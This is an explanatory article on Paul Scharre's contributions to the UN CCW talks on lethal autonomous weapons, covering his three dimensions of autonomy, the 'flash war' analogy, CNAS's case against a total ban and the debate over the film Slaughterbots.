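# Paul Scharre at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

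## What were the Geneva meetings, and what part did Scharre play in them?

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets on their own after a person activates them. States dispute which weapons the term covers. Since 2014 they have discussed the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Paul Scharre addressed several of these meetings as an outside expert and has commented on them in print. He is a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

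### The convention and its meetings

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Protocol IV, for example, pre-emptively banned blinding lasers in 1995. The treaty had 128 parties in November 2026. They meet every year, and normally every five years they hold a Review Conference, which can set or change a mandate for negotiations. The parties work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects.

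In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the first long report on autonomous weapons by a non-governmental organisation (NGO). In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the issue at the Human Rights Council, where Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States all asked for the CCW to deal with it. The CCW's parties agreed on 15 November 2013. Their mandate was only for the chair to convene four days of informal discussion in May 2014 on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", then write a report under his own responsibility. Although the mandate committed nobody to negotiations, a single objection would have blocked it, as Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, points out in *Report on Activities* (2014). The campaign is a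 coalition of NGOs that wants a ban, and her reports are the fullest running account of the early meetings.

Three informal meetings of experts followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94. The chair invited academics, engineers, lawyers and officers (18 in the first year, 34 by the third), and a few of them opened each session with short presentations. Delegations, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the NGOs then asked questions or read out statements. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), the chair issued his report of the 2015 meeting in his personal capacity, and the meeting did not adopt it.

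The parties made the talks more formal at their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to every party, states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It first met on 13–17 November 2017, and the parties have renewed it regularly since. It had two sessions in 2025, ahead of the Review Conference of November 2026. For delegations, the change brought official translation of the key documents and, according to Wareham (2016) in *Report on Activities*, an expectation of a concrete outcome.

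Invited experts and NGOs can get the floor in Geneva fairly easily, but they have no vote and cannot block a decision as a party can. A distinction or phrase that an expert offers has no effect unless a delegation takes it up. Some delegations tired of the experts quite early. By the end of the 2015 meeting, the Indian delegation thought the talks might no longer need outside input, because what they lacked was common ground among the states.

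### Scharre and the Pentagon directive

Scharre served as a US Army Ranger and later worked at the Pentagon as a civilian. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. By the first Geneva meeting, he had moved to CNAS, where he directed the 20YY Warfare Initiative, a programme on future warfare.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US delegation told the 2014 meeting that this covers the whole life of a weapon, from its development to a commander's choice to deploy it in particular circumstances. Developers must rigorously verify and test the weapon. The delegation also described an abort mechanism that makes the weapon destroy itself or hold its fire in unexpected conditions. According to a summary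 from the Jackson School of International Studies, the policy distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected. Senior Pentagon officials had to approve any autonomous weapon outside a few exempted classes before development and again before fielding. In 2016 the US delegation told the meeting that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS, and that it sets out the requirements of the acquisition process.

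Scharre had led the drafting of the directive, which could have affected how delegates heard him, because its wording was in dispute. Most of the states that spoke in 2014 wanted to preserve "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack. The US delegation kept to the directive's wording, and in 2015 it objected that the rival phrase was ambiguous or open to too narrow a reading. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who read the opening statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at the 2015 meeting, wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that Scharre was one of the architects of US policy and perhaps its most effective advocate, and that he took up critics' worries in order to disarm the critics.

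Gubrud was a party to the argument, and he acknowledged that Scharre's concern about automated escalation seemed genuine. Scharre also did not speak for the U.S. government. Michael Meier represented it, and he delivered the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) on the same day that Scharre sat on an expert panel. Still, a delegate from a state that wanted a ban had some reason to treat Scharre as close to the American position. For a delegate who wanted to know how a large military writes rules for such weapons, he was one of the best people to ask.

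### The panel of 13 May 2014

Scharre first spoke in Geneva on the opening afternoon of the first meeting, in a session on technical issues under the German ambassador, Michael Biontino. The organisers wanted an introduction to autonomous technology, its current uses and the elements that future weapons might contain.

Raja Chatila, of France's national research centre, the CNRS, was also on the panel. He divided autonomy into four capacities: collecting data through sensors, interpreting it, making decisions and acting. Each can be simple or elaborate, so he called autonomy a "relative notion". He defined an autonomous weapon as one that could "decide and act without the assistance of another agent". He doubted that machines would soon understand complex, fast-changing situations well enough to do this in real time.

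Scharre instead began by asking where the human belongs in the loop, the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing on it. A human is "in" the loop if the weapon cannot fire until that person acts. He used existing weapons as a guide to later ones, and he observed that people defined autonomous weapons differently, by the level of human control, the complexity of the machine or the tasks it performs.

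The same weapon can count as autonomous by one of these measures and not by another. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, class active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, among the simple autonomous weapons already in service. Such a system is autonomous by task, because it engages targets itself. It hardly qualifies by complexity, and whether it qualifies by human control depends on how much weight one gives to the soldier supervising it. Delegations could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it belonged in the talks.

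Scharre advised the delegates that states should develop "rules of the road" for the appropriate use of autonomous weapons. He also advised against anthropomorphising machines, because a machine responds to inputs from its environment rather than making "decisions".

The call for rules rested on the assumption that some uses would be appropriate, which Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan could not have accepted, since they had called for a ban earlier that same day. The warning about language is more fundamental, and it was hard to reconcile with Chatila's definition, in which an autonomous weapon makes decisions. If Scharre is right, the common objection that no machine should decide who lives and who dies misdescribes what happens. People made the decision earlier, when they set the criteria for a target and launched the weapon, and they remain answerable for it. This is a useful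 corrective to talk of robots with intentions, and it keeps a commander from blaming the equipment. But it does not resolve the worry behind the objection. Whether we say that the machine "decided" or "responded", someone who set criteria hours before an attack has not judged the particular person or vehicle that the weapon eventually hits.

Ten delegations spoke afterwards: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Chile, China, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Sierra Leone and the United States. Most of the recorded discussion concerned definitions. The Canadian delegate found autonomy hard to define because it was subjective and varied with the system. The French delegation thought it premature to write a definition, but it excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems and tied autonomy to a lack of human supervision, unpredictable action and the capacity to adapt to a changing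 environment. The Japanese delegation wanted a common understanding first, including of the line between automatic and autonomous operation.

The US delegation's position was the closest to Scharre's. It told the meeting that "weapons systems don't make decisions". It argued that humans set the criteria, and the machine carries out their decision by matching its inputs against those criteria. The delegation also asked to hear more about the spectrum of autonomy, on which it saw "no clean dividing lines".

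This clearly resembles what Scharre had just told the room, which is unsurprising given where he had worked. Other delegations took sides on the same point over the following year. In the legal session the next day, the Pakistani delegation rejected the comparison with ordinary weapons, saying that this was "a killing machine" and that it was highly debatable whether existing legal principles could simply carry over. In 2015 the Israeli delegation argued, much as Scharre and the Americans had, that LAWS would not really make decisions or exercise judgment, since they would operate as humans had designed and programmed them. By Wareham's count, Israel and the United States were the only states at that meeting to say openly that they were keeping the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. States' choice of verb thus tended to match their policy. A delegate could not adopt Scharre's usage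 as a purely technical clarification, though this doesn't make the usage wrong.

The evidence for the talk is slight. Wareham gives it one paragraph, which she compiled from notes that campaigners and law students took in the room. Her coalition wanted a ban and Scharre did not, but the paragraph reads as a fair summary, and its main points match positions he later took under his own name. It does not show how he argued for them or how much weight he gave each.

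### Later appearances and the CNAS statements

Between meetings, Scharre tried to influence delegates through his writing. In November 2014 he wrote a paper with Michael Horowitz and Kelley Sayler urging the parties to renew the mandate and examine technical questions in more depth. The parties renewed it that week, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was also pressing for more talks, so the paper's effect is unknown. The following April the three wrote a primer for delegates, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), which suggested examining strategic stability more closely, perhaps through a working group. CNAS also held workshops in Washington that winter on meaningful human control and on the ethics of autonomy.

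On 13 April 2015 Scharre joined a second technical panel, with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrea Omicini of the University of Bologna. Russell urged early action and backed a ban, while Scharre focused on risks and the reasons for keeping humans involved. Gubrud saw Scharre as the panel's counterweight. When the GGE held its first session, Scharre was in Geneva as director of CNAS's Technology and National Security Program, according to his press note *Governmental Meetings on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017). On 15 November he spoke to the group about which decisions in war call for human judgment, and CNAS published the text as *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017).

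He next appeared at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though he did not share its call for a ban. Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International moderated, and the other speakers were Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Noel Sharkey of ICRAC. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) dates the event to 12 April 2018, during that spring's GGE session, which fits Scharre's remark there that the talks were in their fifth year. This is his last documented appearance. The GGE went on meeting for years afterwards, and it is unclear whether he spoke at a later session.

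CNAS took the floor as an organisation as well, and those occasions are easy to confuse with his own.

| Date | Occasion | Speaker on record |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2014 | Technical panel, first informal meeting | Scharre |
| 13 April 2015 | General debate, second informal meeting | CNAS, no name |
| 13 April 2015 | Technical panel, second informal meeting | Scharre |
| 14 April 2015 | Statement on technical issues | CNAS, no name |
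| 15 April 2015 | Statement on meaningful human control | CNAS, no name |
| 17 April 2015 | Statement on the way ahead | CNAS, no name |
| 12 April 2016 (text dated 11 April) | General statement, third informal meeting | CNAS, no name |
| 15 November 2017 | Remarks to the first GGE session | Scharre |
| 12 April 2018 | Campaign side event | Scharre |

CNAS posted the 2015 and 2016 texts on its website without naming a speaker. *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015), a list kept by the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, doesn't name the CNAS speaker either, although it names who spoke for six other NGOs in the opening debate. Scharre is an obvious candidate for 2015, but Horowitz and Sayler are also possible. Horowitz, then an adjunct fellow at CNAS, addressed the same meeting as an invited expert on 16 April. Sayler, a researcher there, wrote an account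 of the week, *Postgame* (2015), that links to the CNAS statement.

Fewer people could have delivered the 2016 statement. Scharre and Sayler both attended, according to their press note *Autonomous Weapons at the United Nations* (2016). The dates don't match because the chair postponed the remaining general statements to the next morning to fit the invited experts' travel plans. Scharre may well have drafted the statement, judging by its wording. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) ends with the question of what role people would still want humans to play if they had all the technology they could imagine, and Scharre put nearly the same question in his own name in 2017 and 2018. But colleagues on a joint project borrow each other's lines, and even if he drafted it, someone else could have read it out. The project behind the statements,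 on "ethical autonomy", ran partly out of the initiative Scharre directed, so they are good evidence of the position he worked within, though they are more accurately called CNAS statements than his own.

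## What did Scharre tell delegates an autonomous weapon is, and what dangers did he see?

On 13 April 2015 Scharre used the three measures of autonomy from his first talk to classify weapons. In his text, which CNAS published as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), he treats the measures as independent of each other.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

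One dimension of autonomy is the human's relation to the machine. Scharre calls a machine semi-autonomous if it waits for a human "in the loop" before continuing, supervised autonomous if it continues by itself but a human "on the loop" can stop it, and fully autonomous if the human is "out of the loop" and nobody can intervene. These differences matter most when the machine gets something wrong.

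A machine's complexity is a separate matter. Scharre saw no clear boundaries between automatic, automated, autonomous and intelligent machines. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) had used thermostats as an example two months earlier in a working paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A mechanical thermostat is automatic, a programmable one is automated, and some people would call one that learns a household's habits autonomous. All three run the heating unsupervised.

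The remaining dimension is the task, which Scharre ranked above the others. He compared a toaster with a mine. Both are very simple and work without a person once someone has set them, so the important difference is that a mine blows people up while a toaster browns bread. Calling a machine autonomous therefore means little without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, steers, changes lanes and may pick the route, but a person presumably still chooses the destination.

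The Geneva talks were about machines deciding to attack particular targets. Militaries had long used machines for other tasks, such as tracking targets, timing shots and steering missiles. Under Scharre's definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it also chooses the specific target it hits, with no person making that choice.

### Three weapons, sorted by task

Scharre and Horowitz class a homing missile as semi-autonomous even when a pilot fires it at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies on radar data and may be unable to recall the missile, which might switch on its seeker only near the end of its flight. They class it this way because the pilot decided to attack that aircraft. The missile's short flight and narrow field of view limit it to that target.

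In their automatic modes, ship and base defences such as the American Aegis and Patriot systems pick out incoming missiles by preset rules and fire at them, while a crew watches and can shut them down. Because the crew doesn't choose each target, these are supervised autonomous weapons.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area looking for something to attack. It dives into any enemy radar that fits its criteria, and its operator doesn't know in advance which radar that will be.

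| Weapon | Who picks the specific target? | Can a person stop it? | Autonomous on Scharre's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | The pilot | Often not | No, semi-autonomous |
| Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode | The system | Yes | Yes, supervised |
| Harpy | The system | No | Yes, fully |

A weapon's intelligence doesn't determine whether it is autonomous. The Harpy's sensor doesn't have to be more sophisticated than a homing missile's. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars. The HARM covers at most 90 kilometres at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless someone fires it at a known radar. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for a target. Conversely, a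 missile with excellent target recognition is still semi-autonomous if it uses that ability only to hit a target a person chose.

The scheme is clear, but it can make a weapon's classification depend awkwardly on how the weapon is used. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and they count as semi-autonomous partly because the pilot's tactics ensure that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker activates. Scharre and Horowitz accept this and tell readers to consider a weapon's intended use as well as its seeker, but an inspector can examine a missile much more easily than a pilot's tactics.

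The definition also covers a lot of existing equipment. Scharre told delegates that at least 30 countries already had supervised defensive systems, and the working paper lists those countries. It includes any that "employ or have in development" such a system, so the number with one in service may have been slightly lower. Egypt and Pakistan are on the list, so by Scharre's definition two of the ban's supporters already had autonomous weapons or were developing them. Scharre and Horowitz treat these defences as an exception because militaries use them narrowly, against objects rather than people, with a crew on site who can physically disable them. Those are good reasons to worry less about these systems, but they are not part of the definition.

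### Why militaries might want them

Scharre saw three possible reasons for taking people out of the choice of target. Only speed had already led to deployments, because a barrage of rockets or missiles can arrive faster than a crew could approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a crew supervising the weapon at that pace may be unable to prevent a wrong shot, though they can prevent the ones after it.

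Lost communications are another reason for autonomy, since enemies jam radio links and signals travel badly under water. Scharre said this reason applies only when there is no link at all and the vehicle must hunt moving targets or defend itself. An unmanned aircraft with no link can still strike fixed targets that a person approved beforehand, and a link as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem is enough for a person to approve new ones.

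The last motive is fear of rivals. No country had said that it was building autonomous weapons, but Scharre thought militaries might race to build them simply to avoid being left behind. Believing that a rival might get the weapons could be enough, even without proof that they work.

### Would they appear first where there are few civilians?

Scharre predicted that autonomous weapons, if anyone built them, would most likely appear first under water, in the air, in space or in cyberspace, where there are few or no civilians. He reasoned that it is very hard to build a robot that can tell fighters from civilians on the ground. He expected loitering missiles, adaptive cyber weapons and submarine-hunting vehicles rather than humanoid robots.

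Scharre was right about loitering weapons, but later reports fit poorly with his prediction about where autonomous weapons would be used. Russell's essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell reads this as an autonomous attack, though the quoted words alone don't show who chose the targets.

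On 6 July 2026 a small Russian winged drone, apparently heading for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks. They believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report that relays The New York Times. The claim comes from one side in the war, but if it is correct, Russia has used a fully autonomous weapon in a city.

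Most drones in the war in Ukraine may still fall short of being autonomous weapons. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre described Ukraine's drones as mostly remotely controlled. The Ukrainian agency UNN, in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026), reports that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Vasyl Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report on Ukraine's own forces, *Found It, Hit It, Now Without an Operator* (2026), quotes praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away before the pilot does. Such software could still leave the choice to the pilot.

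Scharre's second motive probably explains why his forecast was wrong. Jamming is heavy along front lines, which run through places where people live. He also assumed that militaries would hold back because it is difficult to tell civilians from fighters. Russell, in the same essay, thought a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time would be good enough by military standards, and his view looks closer to what has happened.

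### Legal, moral and strategic questions

Scharre asked delegates to sort their objections. Some concern whether a weapon can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), for instance by distinguishing civilians from combatants. Others would remain even if it complied perfectly. "Some things are legal, but immoral," he told them. "Some things are legal and moral, but unwise."

The distinction meant that supporters of a ban could not argue that the weapons were illegal just because they were troubling. The Greek delegation raised this problem two days later. According to Wareham, it asked what the legal basis for a prohibition would be if the weapons could comply fully with IHL, and doubted that a general appeal to humanity and public conscience would be enough. But the distinction also weakened the British position that existing law was sufficient, because a weapon can comply with the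 law and still make war more likely. Russell agreed on this point. Welsh (2015) reports in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'* that he called compliance with IHL the wrong question and preferred to ask where a robotic arms race would lead.

Which weapons look dangerous also depends on the objection. Scharre expected autonomous weapons to come first under water and in space, and to endanger the fewest civilians there, but he feared that weapons in those places might destabilize a crisis. A delegate who cares mainly about civilian deaths may therefore be fairly relaxed about them, while one who cares about stability between great powers should find them quite troubling.

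### The flash war

He explained that fear using the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), published during the Geneva meeting, gives the usual account. A mutual fund used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts as fast as possible, and it sold in 20 minutes what would normally take five hours. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them almost at once. Sellers outnumbered buyers, the price plunged, and other traders left the market.

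The same essay gives a simpler example of the mechanism. One bookseller's program always priced a textbook on flies at 1.27059 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's program charged 0.9983 times the first seller's. Either rule would be harmless alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 every round. At that rate, a $100 book would take about 52 rounds to reach the $23.6 million that Amazon eventually displayed.

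Scharre argued that opposing weapons could get into a similar loop, with each side's system reacting to the other's faster than people can follow. Neither side can test the combination in advance, because countries are unlikely to share their algorithms. An error, a hack or false data from the enemy could then set off a reaction that nobody planned, and the other side's system would respond in turn, leading to what he called a "flash war".

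The cause of the crash is less settled than Scharre told delegates. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study that CNAS published in February 2016, he acknowledged that outside researchers disputed the official account and that US prosecutors had charged a London trader with manipulating the market. He concluded that automated trading at the very least made the crash worse. That is enough to support his analogy, and manipulation arguably strengthens it, since an enemy would also try to exploit predictable weapons.

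The most important difference between a market and a war is that regulators can halt a market. After 2010, they extended "circuit breakers", which stop trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. In war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". The Defense One essay shows why the two sides would struggle to stop by themselves. If two countries' cyber defences automatically hacked back at each other, whichever country stopped first would leave itself exposed, even if the operators noticed what was happening. Shares also recovered most of their losses in 2010, but Gubrud pointed out in The New Atlantis that a war between nuclear powers could not be reversed in that way.

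Another difference makes a flash war less likely, at least with physical weapons. A trade takes milliseconds, but a Harpy flies for hours and missiles run out, so people have some time to notice and intervene. The argument that a flash war could happen is therefore most convincing for cyberspace, where the essay set its scenario. There is also little experience to go on. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, defends forecasting in this field but admits that historical data are lacking and that analysts could mistake projections for data.

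Each military could build its own circuit breaker. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed automatic safeguards that would restrict AI systems once fighting passes a set intensity. Scharre preferred to have a person act as the breaker, and his 2016 study tests the idea on two accidents in Iraq. On 24 March 2003 a Patriot crew approved an attack on what the system had labelled a missile but was in fact a British Tornado, and both men aboard died. Nine days later the operator of another battery brought it to "ready", apparently unaware that it would then fire by itself, and it shot down an American F-18. In Scharre's reading, people failed to prevent the accidents but stopped them from multiplying. That is a real benefit in a long war, but in a tense crisis the first mistaken shot may matter most.

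### What the CCW did with the warning

In Geneva, Scharre again proposed "rules of the road" as the remedy. Gubrud had used the flash-crash comparison himself at a CNAS round table. Speaking for ICRAC, he asked whether talks on such rules would legalise the weapons as much as make them safe. He wanted states to avoid creating the problem at all.

In their primer, Scharre and his colleagues had made a more modest suggestion, a working group on strategic stability. They didn't assume that autonomous weapons would always be destabilising, since automated missile defences might calm a crisis by making attack less rewarding.

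According to Wareham, the Chinese delegation warned in the opening debate that autonomous weapons could upset the strategic balance, and the next day the British delegation asked whether they would encourage arms races. But that November the parties agreed to hold another general meeting of up to five days instead of setting up the working group. The meeting's mandate, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), was to "discuss further the questions related to emerging technologies".

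### Russell's case for moving faster

Russell told the same panel that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not hold up an agreement. He wanted early action because AI was advancing quickly. Scharre had argued nearly the opposite in February. In an interview that CNAS reposted as *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015), he complained that NGOs wanted to ban something nobody could define.

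Scharre and Russell defined an autonomous weapon in almost the same way. *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Russell, 2019), which follows the outline of Russell's Geneva address, compares such a weapon to a chess program that picks its own moves. Russell's criterion is that an algorithm selects the specific targets after the mission starts and no person has approved them. Scharre also used the example of a chess computer, to show that a machine can act on its own without being self-aware.

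Scharre and Russell disagreed about borderline cases. Russell thought that experts could tell from a weapon's hardware or software whether it left people in control, but that is difficult for a missile whose status depends on how a pilot uses it. He also set aside missile defences as autonomous but not lethal, because they target missiles. But the crew of the Tornado died when one of those defences mistook their aircraft for a missile. Scharre was right that a treaty would need careful drafting to deal with such cases.

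Russell worried most about scale, because a few people can launch enormous numbers of weapons if none needs its own operator. In the 2019 remarks he estimated that a single container truck could carry about a million small armed drones. He recalls that when he addressed the CCW again in 2017, the Russian ambassador dismissed such weapons as science fiction, 25 or 30 years away. Scharre never took that view, and his primer told delegates that simple autonomous weapons were already possible. But he and Horowitz thought that calling for a ban before understanding the weapons was "putting the cart before the horse". Russell has the stronger argument about timing, because the technology advanced before states agreed on what to call it.

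## What limits did Scharre favour, and why not a total ban?

Scharre opposed a total ban but wanted some regulation of autonomous weapons. He started from what the laws of war require of people and asked how much of that work a machine could do for them. CNAS made this argument in two statements in Geneva, and Scharre made it under his own name in 2017 and 2018.

### Duties that stay the same

The argument appears in CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015), from the last day of that year's meeting. CNAS told delegates to ask whether people could use the weapon lawfully, not whether a machine could judge proportionality or tell a civilian from a soldier, because the laws of war bind people and a machine is a tool. On this view, the same weapon might be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a city.

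A year later CNAS applied the point to a treaty. Sensors and software improve while a commander's legal duties stay the same, so a rule based on what machines can do today may soon be out of date. This is why CNAS ended the 2016 statement with a question asking delegates to imagine having every possible technology.

Scharre used the board game Go to show how quickly such a rule could become outdated. In November 2017, he recalled that when delegates met in 2016, the AI company DeepMind had just released AlphaGo, which learned from 30 million human moves and beat the top human player. A month before he spoke, DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. After three days it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0.

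This is good evidence of how fast AI was progressing but poor evidence about war, because Go has fixed rules and every game gives the program a clear result. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre similarly said he thought AI was best suited to tasks with good data and a clear measure of success. He gave a more relevant example at the campaign's side event in April 2018. According to Digital Watch, he recalled that technical experts in 2014 had not expected machines to be good at recognising objects, but by 2018 they were.

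If the technology were perfect, someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes would have no objection left, while someone who thinks a person should answer for every killing would object as much as before. In Geneva, Scharre mostly left it to states to say which decisions they would keep. He gave more of his own answer in the 80,000 Hours interview. People can follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and he wasn't sure that AI would understand the consequences in the same way. Unlike that doubt, his view that somebody should bear moral responsibility for killing doesn't depend on the limits of AI. Scharre, who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, conceded that this burden falls unfairly on a few soldiers, but he wondered whether wars would become more likely or more deadly if nobody lost sleep over them.

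### The 2016 tests

In its 2016 statement, CNAS also set out what the law requires of people who use a weapon. They need enough information about the weapon, the targets and the particular context, and enough time to make an informed decision that the attack is lawful. They must be able to decide when the weapon is no longer appropriate and the attack should stop. The weapon's autonomy must also have limits, so that a failure does not cause a catastrophe.

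None of this requires anyone to watch the weapon all the way to its target or to have perfect information. CNAS pointed out that militaries already use cruise missiles without either. People choose and check the target before launch, and the missile then flies there by itself.

The example fits the tests for information and time well, since people can do the checking beforehand. It fits the test for the ability to stop less well, because a crew can't call back every missile. CNAS presumably meant that commanders must be able to end an attack as a whole, for instance by launching nothing more. The bounds on autonomy, such as a small search area and a ten-minute search, then have to restrict the damage from weapons already in the air.

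The Harpy is harder to judge because its operator doesn't know which radar it will hit. CNAS set no threshold for "sufficient" information, so two delegations could accept the tests and still disagree about such a weapon.

Noel Sharkey of ICRAC raised a different problem at the 2018 side event. He described several levels of supervision, from a person who selects the targets to one who has a few moments to veto the program's choice. He argued that people tend to trust what a computer suggests, and that someone who only has to approve a target doesn't look for evidence against it. A person could therefore have the information and time and still approve a mistake. The Patriot crew that approved the attack on a British Tornado in 2003 may be an example. The tests would be stronger if they also covered training and how a system presents targets to its operator.

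### The case against a total ban

CNAS thought that supporters of a ban inferred too much from the machines that existed at the time. Speaking for Human Rights Watch in April 2015, Goose argued in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that distinction and proportionality require human judgment, which machines are unlikely ever to attain. That same week, CNAS asked whether it was so hard to imagine a computer that could tell a rifle from a rake better than a person can.

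CNAS also thought a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. The sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might someday help a weapon avoid civilians, and CNAS did not want states to rule this out in advance. Scharre still made this argument in the 80,000 Hours interview, calling it "super strong". Air forces in the Second World War devastated whole cities because they could not reliably hit a single factory or bridge, and precision-guided bombs changed that. He added that the argument depends on whether a military is trying to spare civilians, and some are not.

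This argument against a ban on autonomous weapons is weaker than it first looks. Under Scharre's definition, a ban would still let a military use the same software to warn a pilot that the man on screen is holding a rake. The military would lose the benefit only when nobody had the time or radio link to make the choice, and CNAS did not show that civilians would gain much in those cases.

Goose cited the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. He recalled that it had initially met much stronger opposition than a ban on autonomous weapons had so far. Military lawyers had also called bans on landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unachievable, but states adopted them in 1997 and 2008.

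Scharre counted all three bans as real examples of restraint, but in a 2017 Time article he compared them with failed attempts to ban crossbows, firearms and air attacks on cities. He concluded that a weapon is easier to ban when few countries have it, people widely find it horrifying and it brings little military benefit. Blinding lasers fit that description much better than autonomous weapons, which could offer speed and resistance to jamming. He also worried about cheating, because a treaty that disarmed only law-abiding states would be "the worst of all possible worlds" if the weapons proved decisive.

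So far Scharre has been right about the politics. Goose expected a comprehensive ban within a few years, but the CCW's talks in November 2026 ended without binding rules (Foulkes, *Killer robots*, 2026). Goose predicted military behaviour better. He found it "inconceivable" that militaries would keep such weapons to a few carefully limited roles once they had them, and if Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, the weapons have already spread well beyond ship defence and radar hunting.

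Two of Goose's objections don't depend on how good the machines are. He argued that it would be virtually impossible, in most situations, to hold anyone personally accountable for what a fully autonomous weapon did. He also put great weight on the conviction that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines, an objection that campaigners often express in terms of human dignity. CNAS came close to conceding this moral objection in its 2015 statement, which called a world without people in such decisions "a disturbing future". On accountability, its tests suggest that the person who had the information and the time made the decision and is responsible for it. That works if the weapon does roughly what this person foresaw, but it is much less convincing if the software picks a target that the operator had no reason to expect.

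By 2018 Scharre and the campaigners were using similar language. The campaign wanted to ban weapons that select targets and use force without meaningful human control. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the side event that states already agreed on the need for human control, whatever they called it. If so, a rule requiring such control would itself ban every weapon without it. Scharre also wanted people to keep control, but he concluded that states should regulate the weapons and discuss their limits.

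The campaigners were right about the logic, because any requirement bans whatever fails to meet it. But how much a control requirement bans depends on what "control" means. If a person has to choose each target, the rule bans every weapon Scharre defines as autonomous, including a Patriot battery in automatic mode. If control means passing CNAS's tests, the rule would allow some autonomous weapons. States could agree on the phrase without settling which meaning applies.

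### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017, during the GGE's first session, supporters of a ban released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. Stuart Russell told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he wrote the original one-page outline and that the Future of Life Institute, an NGO, funded the production (Crowder 2017). In the film, terrorists get hold of tiny drones that use facial recognition to find people and fire an explosive charge into their heads, and mass killings follow. According to *Drone Swarms*, a study that the US government published, Russell wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

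Scharre criticised the film a month later in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but said the film failed as an argument for a ban. Its plot assumes that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to keep them from terrorists, that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks, and that people would have no effective defence. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an essay against a ban, quotes him as calling these assumptions anything from questionable to "completely fanciful". He thought something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. He also thought it was too late to keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and a treaty between states would do little about that.

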